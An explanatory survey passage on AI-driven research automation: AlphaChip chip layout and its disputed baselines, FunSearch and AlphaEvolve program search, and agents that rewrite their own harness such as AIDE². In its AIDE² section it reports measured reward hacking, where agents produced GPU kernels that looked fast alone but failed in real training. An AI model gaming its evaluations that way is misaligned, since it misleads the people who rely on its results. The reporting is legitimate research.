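A chip block contains macros, which are large components such as memory units, and many small logic gates called standard cells. Laying out a block means deciding where each one goes, and engineers can spend weeks or months on it. Long wires slow the chip down and use more power, and too many wires through one area make it impossible to connect everything.

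Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system for this in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), and Google later named it AlphaChip. A neural network reads the list of components and connections, then places the macros on a grid one at a time. A conventional method fills in the standard cells. Only then does the network receive its reward:

R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

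The weights λ and γ set how much crowded wires and crowded components count in the score. To estimate the wirelength quickly, the program draws a box around each group of connected points and adds its width to its height. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) need a box 3 wide and 4 high, so they count as 7. Unlike AlphaTensor's empty board, this score is an approximation, and a layout that scores well can still turn out worse than expected once engineers have routed the wires.

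AlphaChip first trained on up to 20 blocks from earlier TPUs, then trained further on the block it had to lay out. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that this second stage took under six hours and produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area.

Google says it has used AlphaChip layouts in every TPU generation since. In a 2024 post, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it reported the following figures, with wirelength measured against the layouts of its own engineers:

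| Chip | Blocks laid out by AlphaChip | Reduction in wirelength |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | 25 | 6.2% |

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics have mostly accepted that Google used AlphaChip's layouts. They doubt that the layouts were good because of reinforcement learning, since older methods might have done as well or better.

Their main alternative is simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s and involves no learning. It moves components at random and keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), which lets it escape mediocre layouts. The "temperature" T falls as the search proceeds. A change that raises the cost by 0.02 has a 37% chance of being accepted when T is 0.02, but only about 2% when T is 0.005.

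Mirhoseini and colleagues had tried simulated annealing and found it worse than their learned system. A second group inside Google, led by Satrajit Chatterjee, disagreed. In *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* (2022), a better implementation of simulated annealing beat the learned system. Google said the study did not meet its standards for publication.

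*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, is the most thorough outside test of AlphaChip. The team took Google's released code, rebuilt the missing parts and ran it on openly available chip designs. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence usually did better. The team also found that Google's code benefited from starting positions supplied by commercial software, which the 2021 paper had not made clear. Kahng had praised the original work in a commentary for *Nature*, which published the 2021 paper, but he retracted the commentary in 2023.

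Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, collected these objections and added others. One was that the "under six hours" figure leaves out pre-training time.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). Their strongest point was that the San Diego group had done no pre-training, although learning from earlier blocks was central to the method. They also said that the group had used about a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested designs for older manufacturing processes. They said the starting positions only helped to group the standard cells and made no measurable difference to the results.

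The objection about pre-training is fair, but outsiders could not easily have addressed it, because Google did not release a pre-trained network until 2024 and the TPU blocks it had used for training are private. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2025), the San Diego group tested the method again with pre-training, compared it with a stronger version of simulated annealing, and again found that annealing generally did better.

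*Nature* added a warning to the 2021 paper in 2023. After an investigation, it removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors in 2024. The disagreement remains unresolved, mainly because the two sides rely on different evidence. Google's chips show that the layouts are good enough to manufacture and, by its own measurements, better than its engineers' layouts. They don't show that AlphaChip beats well-tuned annealing on the same blocks, and Google hasn't published a test of this that outsiders could repeat. On public designs, the evidence favours the critics.

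Pre-training is the part of the dispute that matters most for recursive improvement. Simulated annealing starts from scratch on every chip, but a network that learns from earlier blocks could become a better designer with each generation. This would resemble R1, the first part of Luo and colleagues' test. The rising figures for wirelength fit that idea but don't establish it, because the blocks, the software and the engineers' own layouts also changed between generations.

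### The hardware route to recursive improvement

Of the three systems, AlphaChip can contribute most directly to its own development. It helps lay out TPUs, which can train neural networks, including a later version of AlphaChip. The effect is probably tiny.

Layout is a small part of what makes a chip fast. Google has not published how much AlphaChip sped up any TPU as a whole, and using 6.2% less wire in 25 blocks does not make a chip 6.2% faster. Google says Trillium has 4.7 times the peak computing speed of TPU v5e, and attributes the increase to larger multiplication units and a faster clock. People made those design decisions. Hardware is also only one source of progress in AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware raises the computing available per dollar by a factor of about 1.5, while better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a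 factor of about three.

Second, AlphaChip gains little from a faster chip. Its final training on a block already takes only hours, whereas designing and manufacturing a new chip takes years. The value of *a* in Burtsev's formula would be close to zero, because a better chip barely raises the productivity of the next round of layout.

A larger effect would require automating much more of chip design. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to attempt this, and it raised $300 million in January 2026. It plans to use AI to design better chips and use those chips to train better AI, with a design cycle short enough for the loop to matter. The plan goes well beyond placing macros, since it includes deciding what the chip should compute and checking that the finished design works.

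## Program search with a language model: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip each needed a network trained for one game. A language model that writes code can propose candidate solutions to many problems without further training, because a program can describe a sorting method, a circuit or a scheduling rule. An evaluator runs and scores each program, and good programs are added to later prompts as examples for the model to improve on. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so the search's progress is stored in its collection of programs.

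AutoML-Zero and the search that found Lion used a similar loop but changed programs at random. A language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code, so its changes are much more likely to produce a working program.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this approach well known. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, among others. Each point in this problem is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points in which no three add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. For n = 2, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. The aim is to find the largest cap set for a given n, and mathematicians know its size only up to n = 6.

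The researchers wrote an evaluator that measures the size of a cap set. They also wrote a skeleton program that builds one by repeatedly adding the point with the highest priority that breaks no rule. FunSearch only had to write the short function that assigns the priorities:

1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. It puts them in a prompt, worse version first, followed by the heading of a new version.
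3. The language model writes the new version.
4. The evaluator runs it and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
5. The system stores the surviving functions with their scores and repeats the cycle.

FunSearch divides the programs into separate populations, called islands, to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island.

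The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority. After about a million samples from the model, it found a cap set of 512 points for n = 8, larger than any known before.

The researchers could also learn by interpreting the code themselves. In a related problem, they noticed that a winning program treated 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the positions within any group left the resulting set unchanged. They used this symmetry to define a better search space and construct larger sets than the search had found without it.

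### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the method to much larger programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | one Python function, up to 20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many chips at once |
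| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, test results and background material |
| Effect of a larger language model | no benefit | better results |

The user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change. The language model writes edits, each giving a passage of the program and its replacement. In the 2025 version, the fast model Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally added better ones. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on new programs first, and runs the tests that need more computation only on programs that pass.

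For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer. Each program might have 1,000 seconds to improve on the best answer so far. Across more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve found its method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications by evolving a search program. The starting program used ordinary gradient-based optimization to look for multiplication methods. The final version came after 15 successive changes, which included replacing Adam with AdamW, adding random noise, and penalising values far from a whole or half number. These are all familiar kinds of trick in machine learning, and a model that had never learned from the field's literature would have been less likely to suggest them.

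Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. On matrix multiplication, it did significantly worse in each of these cases:

- the model saw only the original program, never its earlier attempts;
- the prompt contained no background material;
- the model could not suggest changes to its own instructions;
- the model could edit only the loss function;
- the system used only a small language model.

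They repeated the first two tests on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, and again got worse results. Hiding the earlier attempts removes both the feedback from them and the selection among them, so the experiment shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not that the benefit requires an evolving population.

### Effects on Google's own AI work

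AlphaEvolve's most widespread early use was in Google's data centers, where a program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processors are half idle. An early version of AlphaEvolve found this rule for ranking machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory. If the job would use half of each on one machine, that machine's score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would use 80% of the free processor capacity and 20% of the free memory on another, the score is −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. Borg would choose the first machine over the second because the job keeps its two resources in balance.

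Measurements after deployment showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had already been in use for over a year. Google chose it over a deep reinforcement-learning system because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

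AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. It improved a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using measured running times on TPUs as the score. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. The optimization took days, while earlier engineering work had taken several months.

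Another experiment made a version of FlashAttention, a kernel for the transformer's attention operation, 32% faster. That version is used to run trained models rather than to train them.

AlphaEvolve contributed less to chip design. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU, but software used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

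Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. The payments company Klarna, an outside user, says AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

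The kernel completed a feedback loop, since Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training. But training a model in 1% less time doesn't make it better at writing kernels. The speedup helps later research only by freeing computing time, and another 1% would have to come from a different improvement.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving its own method when the model revises its instructions during a search. The experiment that removed this feature suggests that the revisions help, but it covered only the problem on which the instructions evolved. R1, the first part of Luo and colleagues' test for recursive improvement, requires a gain on new problems. Unlike some later agents, AlphaEvolve also doesn't edit its own search code.

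### A case from systems research

Researchers outside Google have obtained useful results with open-source versions of the method. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one called OpenEvolve on 11 problems in computer systems. One problem involved "spot" machines, which cloud companies rent out at 60% to 90% below the normal price but can take back at any time. Moving a job to another machine causes a delay. The task is to finish each job by its deadline as cheaply as possible.

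The best published policy, from an award-winning 2024 paper, tracks whether a job is on schedule. When the job falls behind, the policy takes any available spot machine, even one likely to disappear before much work gets done. OpenEvolve started from a simpler policy and tested its programs in that paper's simulator. GPT-5 wrote 20% of the proposals and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest.

The winning policy appeared at iteration 389 of 400. It tracks recent availability, and if there is time to spare, it waits for a stable machine instead of taking an unreliable one. It met every deadline and raised cost savings over the published policy by an average of 7%, and by up to 16.7% in individual cases. The search took five hours and cost less than $20.

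Those figures exclude the time people spent writing the prompt and setting up the evaluator, which Cheng and colleagues put at a few hours to a few days per problem. They divide systems research into five stages and say their method automates two, finding a solution and evaluating it. In their survey of 31 doctoral students, those two stages took up just over 40% of research time.

Setting up a problem can take far longer in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to find goals and constraints that would guide the system to valid solutions.

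### Stronger and weaker models in the same loop

Early evidence suggested that general ability matters little in program search, since putting a better language model into the same loop did not seem to produce better programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results were "not too sensitive" to the choice of model, provided it had been trained on enough code. They mainly used Codey, a version of Google's general language model PaLM 2 with extra training on code, and compared it with StarCoder, an open model for code.

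AlphaEvolve benefited from stronger models, while FunSearch did not. This is likely because FunSearch wrote functions of at most 20 lines and could make a million attempts. When a program runs to hundreds of lines and each test takes hours, the search can't make enough attempts to compensate for poor proposals.

In a more recent comparison, *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several search methods with three language models on 40 programming-contest problems that have no known exact solution. Each search could use 600,000 tokens per problem. In the table, "best of many" means the model writes separate programs and the system keeps the best. "Refinement" means the model revises a program after seeing its test results. FlashEvolve, their own method, makes short series of revisions and usually starts each new series from the best program so far.

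| Search method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of many | 1431 | 1578 | 1843 |
| One long refinement | 1607 | 1523 | 1834 |
| Several separate refinements | 1608 | 1656 | 1868 |
| FlashEvolve | 1664 | 1635 | 1874 |

Changing the model usually made more difference than changing the search. With Gemini 3 Flash, even the simplest method beat every method in the table that used another model. The comparison is rough, because the experiments with different models ran in separate batches.

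The best scores also came from a model in Google's faster, cheaper Flash line, so the ranking probably reflects skill at this kind of programming more than overall ability.

A search may not need a strong model throughout. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) found that most progress comes early and that cheap models achieve much of it at lower cost. Its system, RelayEvolve, explores with a cheap model and passes the most promising programs to a strong one to refine. This resembles Ferreira and colleagues' hybrid method for hyperparameter tuning, which worked almost as well with a tiny language model.

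### Random sampling against ShinkaEvolve

If the choice of model matters so much, the evolutionary part of the system may matter less than its designers assumed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) tested this. Its main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that Sakana AI released in 2025 and designed to need fewer samples than earlier systems. ShinkaEvolve keeps an archive of programs on several islands, shows the model one program to change and others to draw on, and can use several language models. It has tens of settings.

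Gideoni and colleagues compared it with two much simpler methods:

- Random sampling gives the model the same prompt every time and keeps the best program.
- Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then adds three that ran successfully to the prompt for the next 20. It picks the three at random, without favouring high scores. After ten rounds it starts again.

ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and sequential sampling each had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert advice. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six.

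| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
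| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Each count includes two ties. Random sampling was better than ShinkaEvolve on two problems and worse on five, while sequential sampling was better on four and worse on three. ShinkaEvolve still gained little from its extra complexity, particularly as it took about ten hours per problem and the simple methods took one to three. The comparison was not set up to make ShinkaEvolve look bad, since one of the three researchers works at Sakana AI and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs.

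Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method. On ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat the AIDE agent on six, and random sampling beat it on only two.

In another test, the methods designed workflows for answering competition mathematics questions. The results were mostly noise because the searches picked workflows that had been lucky on a small set of questions. On new questions, these workflows did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

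The uncertainty inequality shows how much results depend on the way people set up a problem. The task is to lower a bound by building a suitable function from standard polynomials. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and every search lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by hand, allowing eight polynomials instead of four and rescaling them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the original search had.

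Expert advice in the prompt also had a large effect. For example, ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests how to place the larger and smaller circles and which optimization software to use. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because its writers had tailored it to ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

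As Gideoni and colleagues note, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) similarly reports that, in tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem could determine whether the system improved a bound or got stuck.

These findings resemble Li and Talwalkar's on architecture search, and researchers were again slow to compare their systems with random search. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommending and ranking content, none of which had been compared with a random search given an equal budget.

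### Replies to the random-sampling result

Defenders of evolutionary search can object that $20 is too little for its advantages to appear. AlphaEvolve probably spent far more per problem, and it beat sequential sampling on five of the nine, most clearly on the kissing number. Gideoni and colleagues answer that ShinkaEvolve's own circle-packing experiment cost only about $12. They also cite a later paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, where a very simple search rivalled AlphaEvolve at finding mathematical proofs with budgets of hundreds of dollars. This evidence makes the result harder to dismiss, but it doesn't explain AlphaEvolve's lead on the kissing number. AlphaEvolve also had more expert guidance, so that lead may not be due to the budget.

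A more serious weakness is that Gideoni and colleagues, to save money, ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each of the nine problems. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary methods on five tasks, varying both the number of separate runs and the length of each. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. A result from one run at one budget can therefore favour either side by chance.

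Some repeated experiments do favour evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that share out a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution found better programs throughout its runs, while prompting without feedback improved little after the first few attempts.

Xu and colleagues help explain why the results differ. In their main experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the contest's official rules, ShinkaEvolve scored 1402, roughly the same as best-of-many sampling at 1426, while separate refinements scored 1560. Feedback from tests helped a great deal, but ShinkaEvolve's archive did not. Long prompts full of archived programs used so many tokens that ShinkaEvolve tested only 27 programs per problem, compared with 54 for separate refinements. In an earlier set of runs, ShinkaEvolve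 remained 108 points behind FlashEvolve even with twice as many tokens.

This fits AlphaEvolve's own tests, in which hiding earlier attempts made results worse. Simple refinement also shows the model its earlier attempts but needs no islands or large archive. However, Xu and colleagues used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, and refinement's advantage over sampling was less clear with other models and other kinds of problem.

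Papers on later evolutionary systems report better efficiency. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ask the model for several different programs in one call, and for more when progress stalls. They report that this gave better and steadier results than the systems they compared it with, at equal spending and with five runs per setting. These may be real improvements, but simple methods can also beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, so beating them doesn't show that a complicated search is worthwhile.

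### How specialised these systems are

AlphaEvolve automates the same two research jobs as architecture search, proposing candidates and evaluating them. Google began selling it to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that the customer must supply a starting program, mark the parts that may change and write the evaluator. A director at the software company JetBrains says that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". AlphaEvolve cannot handle problems that require experiments by hand, because a program has to score every candidate.

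AlphaEvolve is specialised in the work it does, but it can move from matrix multiplication to data-center scheduling with a new evaluator and starting program. That flexibility comes from the general-purpose model inside it, which can read a description of an unfamiliar problem and draw on techniques from many fields. AlphaEvolve therefore isn't good evidence that systems without general competence can automate research.

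FunSearch is better evidence for that view. It made a mathematical discovery with a fairly weak model, and StarCoder had been trained mainly on code. But people had reduced the model's task to writing one short function, and even StarCoder had learned from a far wider range of human work than AlphaTensor or a Zoph and Le controller. Nobody appears to have published a more direct test, which would put a model trained only on code into AlphaEvolve's loop and give it a problem as demanding as the Gemini kernel.

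## Research agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, but it does not change the code that runs its own search. That code, called a harness, is also a program, so an agent that can edit programs can edit its own harness, test the new version and build on it if it works better.

### From proofs to tests

The best-known theoretical design for a self-rewriting program requires proof that each rewrite will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that starts with two pieces of software. One works on the task, perhaps badly, and the other searches for mathematical proofs. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility, which is typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life:

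u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each moment and T is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than keeping the present code. If it finds both, the machine switches. The replacement can change anything, including the proof searcher.

A system that keeps its present code can still search longer and find something better. A proof that switching now is best therefore also proves that further searching isn't worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. The argument also applies to a narrow system, since its utility function could cover a single task, such as factorising large numbers.

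A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. For agents built on language models, that rules out nearly every improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which might help one agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's model was trained. A better theorem prover wouldn't solve this, because nobody can write axioms that predict how a language model will respond to a new tool.

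Their system, also called the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the proof with a test. It began with one simple coding agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. The system then repeated four steps 80 times:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. Have it read the logs of its own test results and propose a new feature for itself.
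3. Have it write that feature into its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and archive it if it can still edit code.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of changes to existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents learned, for example, to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts and choose the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

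In a control experiment, the original agent did all the rewriting. Its early rewrites helped, but progress soon tapered off, so letting the improved agents do the rewriting seems to have mattered. This benefit depends on the agents improving at programming, because rewriting an agent is a programming task. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

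### How AIDE² works

AIDE², which the company Weco AI released in September 2026, selects agents for their skill at AI research rather than at general programming. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues describe its two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both its language model and the cost of running its programs. It edits the code, sees the new score and tries again until the money runs out. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade g is the average of these hidden scores over T tasks:

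g = (1/T) Σₜ (hidden score on task t)

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. The rewrite replaces that version only if its grade is higher.

The hidden grade makes it harder for a rewrite to win by overfitting. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite also cannot win by using more resources.

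The tasks involved training machine-learning models, solving optimization problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. The inner loop used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model. The outer loop used the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 because proposing a rewrite costs far less than grading one.

Weco AI's production agent, which people had developed over two years, did the rewriting and stayed the same throughout the main run. The research agent it rewrote began as a stripped-down version of AIDE, the company's earlier agent. Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next, but the improved agents did not rewrite themselves.

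### Seven accepted rewrites

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-built agent. In two more runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The final grade probably overstates how good the winner is, because the highest of many noisy grades is usually partly luck. The human-built agent did not benefit from that kind of selection.

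The final agent, AIDE₈₅ (named after the step that produced it), searches differently from the original. The original always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ sorts its solutions by five strategies, such as making cautious changes, rewriting aggressively or keeping things simple. It usually picks a strategy with a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form chooses the highest value of

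average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of steps so far and n is the number spent on that strategy. After 50 steps, a strategy with an average of 0.70 over 40 tries gets 0.70 + 0.44 = 1.14. One with an average of 0.60 over five tries gets 0.60 + 1.25 = 1.85, so the agent tries the less-explored strategy next. Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also takes its best solution and develops it under a different strategy, in case the current approach has run out of ideas.

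AIDE₈₅ also keeps a shorter memory than the original agent, which put its full history of programs and their output into its main prompts. Those prompts kept growing and sometimes exceeded what the model could read. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary instead, and if at least 15% of its programs have crashed, it adds up to three recurring error messages as a warning. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times smaller than the original agent's on one held-out benchmark and about 50 times smaller on two others. Smaller prompts cost less, which leaves money for more attempts.

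Not every change was useful. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but the researchers replayed it and found that it had never changed a choice. Another change repaired one task's hidden scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed if a single one crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the agent's grade without making the agent better at research.

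The accepted changes and most of the rejected ones resemble techniques that engineers already use. AIDE² tried separate populations with occasional migration, much like the islands in FunSearch, and the grade fell by 0.021.

### Results on tasks outside the loop

The loop selected for high grades, so other tasks are a better test. Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had not influenced the search. The table includes AIDE₄₇, the best agent from the first half of the run. Higher is better in every column.

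| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest problems) | MLE-Bench (Kaggle contests) | FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

AIDE₈₅ clearly improved on the stripped-down agent it started from. On FML-Bench, every agent had the same number of steps, so its gain there did not come from making more attempts. It beat the human-built agent by a wide margin only on the contest problems and the weather task. The contest result is less impressive because the human-built agent did no better there than the starting agent. On the two machine-learning benchmarks, AIDE₈₅'s lead over the human-built agent was small enough to be due to chance.

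The weather task was to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program, which was unlike anything in the selection set. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ found the same kind of improvement in all three of their runs, while the other two agents each found something comparable at most once. But AIDE₈₅ clearly beat AIDE₄₇ only on the contest problems, so the second half of the search added little.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking. Agents wrote GPU kernels and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster by itself but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup there. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

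The test covered 38 cases, so the fall from 55% to 32% was from 21 cases to 12, and the lead over the human-built agent was only three cases. The experiment did not identify the cause of the fall. It may be a line in AIDE₈₅'s prompts reminding the model that hidden data will decide its score. Another possible cause is that the hidden grade favoured agents whose results held up on new data, which is close to selecting against reward hacking. The measure is also imperfect because an agent that found fewer speedups would have fewer chances to be counted as reward hacking.

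### The ignition test

A better research agent is not necessarily better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with what they call the ignition test. In three runs, they put AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and had it rewrite a copy of itself for 50 steps. In three other runs, the human-built agent rewrote the same starting copy.

The average grade ended at 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ doing the rewriting and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent. With three runs per arm, the results varied too much to show whether AIDE₄₇ is a better improver, a worse one or equally good. It was at least not obviously worse, whereas VeLO, the learned optimizer, had failed when used to train a copy of its own design.

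A decisive test would need many more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d between the arms, at the usual standard of significance, each arm needs about

n = 16 (s/d)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation of the final grade from run to run. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between individual grades as noise, so 0.01 is a reasonable guess for s. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would then take 16 runs per arm. Detecting a difference of 0.002, the gap they observed, would take 400.

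They call such a test prohibitively costly. As a rough illustration, suppose that grading one rewrite takes 60 research runs at $5 each, the spending limit on two of the outside benchmarks. A 50-step run would then cost $15,000, so the 32-run test would cost about $480,000 and the 800-run test $12 million. Checking the final agents on the outside benchmarks would add at most $875 per agent, plus the cost of 54 runs each on FML-Bench, which has no dollar limit. The real cost could be several times higher or lower, but it would clearly far exceed the cost of finding one better agent.

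The test was also demanding. AIDE₄₇ descends from the stripped-down agent, which the experiment did not run in the outer loop. If that agent did much worse there than AIDE₄₇, the rewrites would have made a better improver, though not one that surpasses the result of two years of human work.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, provides stronger evidence that agents can get better at improving agents. It lets agents also edit the part of themselves that proposes changes. The agents first improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then built agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes rather than the part that does tasks. The agents had, for instance, added a lasting memory and a record of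 past performance.

This comes close to meeting Luo and colleagues' requirement that an improver get better with experience (R1). It doesn't show that each gain makes the next one easier, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Choosing agents by their own test scores may also be the wrong way to find good improvers. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose designers found that an agent's benchmark score doesn't always match its potential for further improvement. Their system rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. AIDE² uses only the agent's own score, so it could discard an excellent improver because its research was mediocre.

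### Harness against model

None of these experiments changed the language models' weights, so all the gains came from the harness. Much of an agent's research ability may therefore lie in ordinary code, and the model may need only modest competence.

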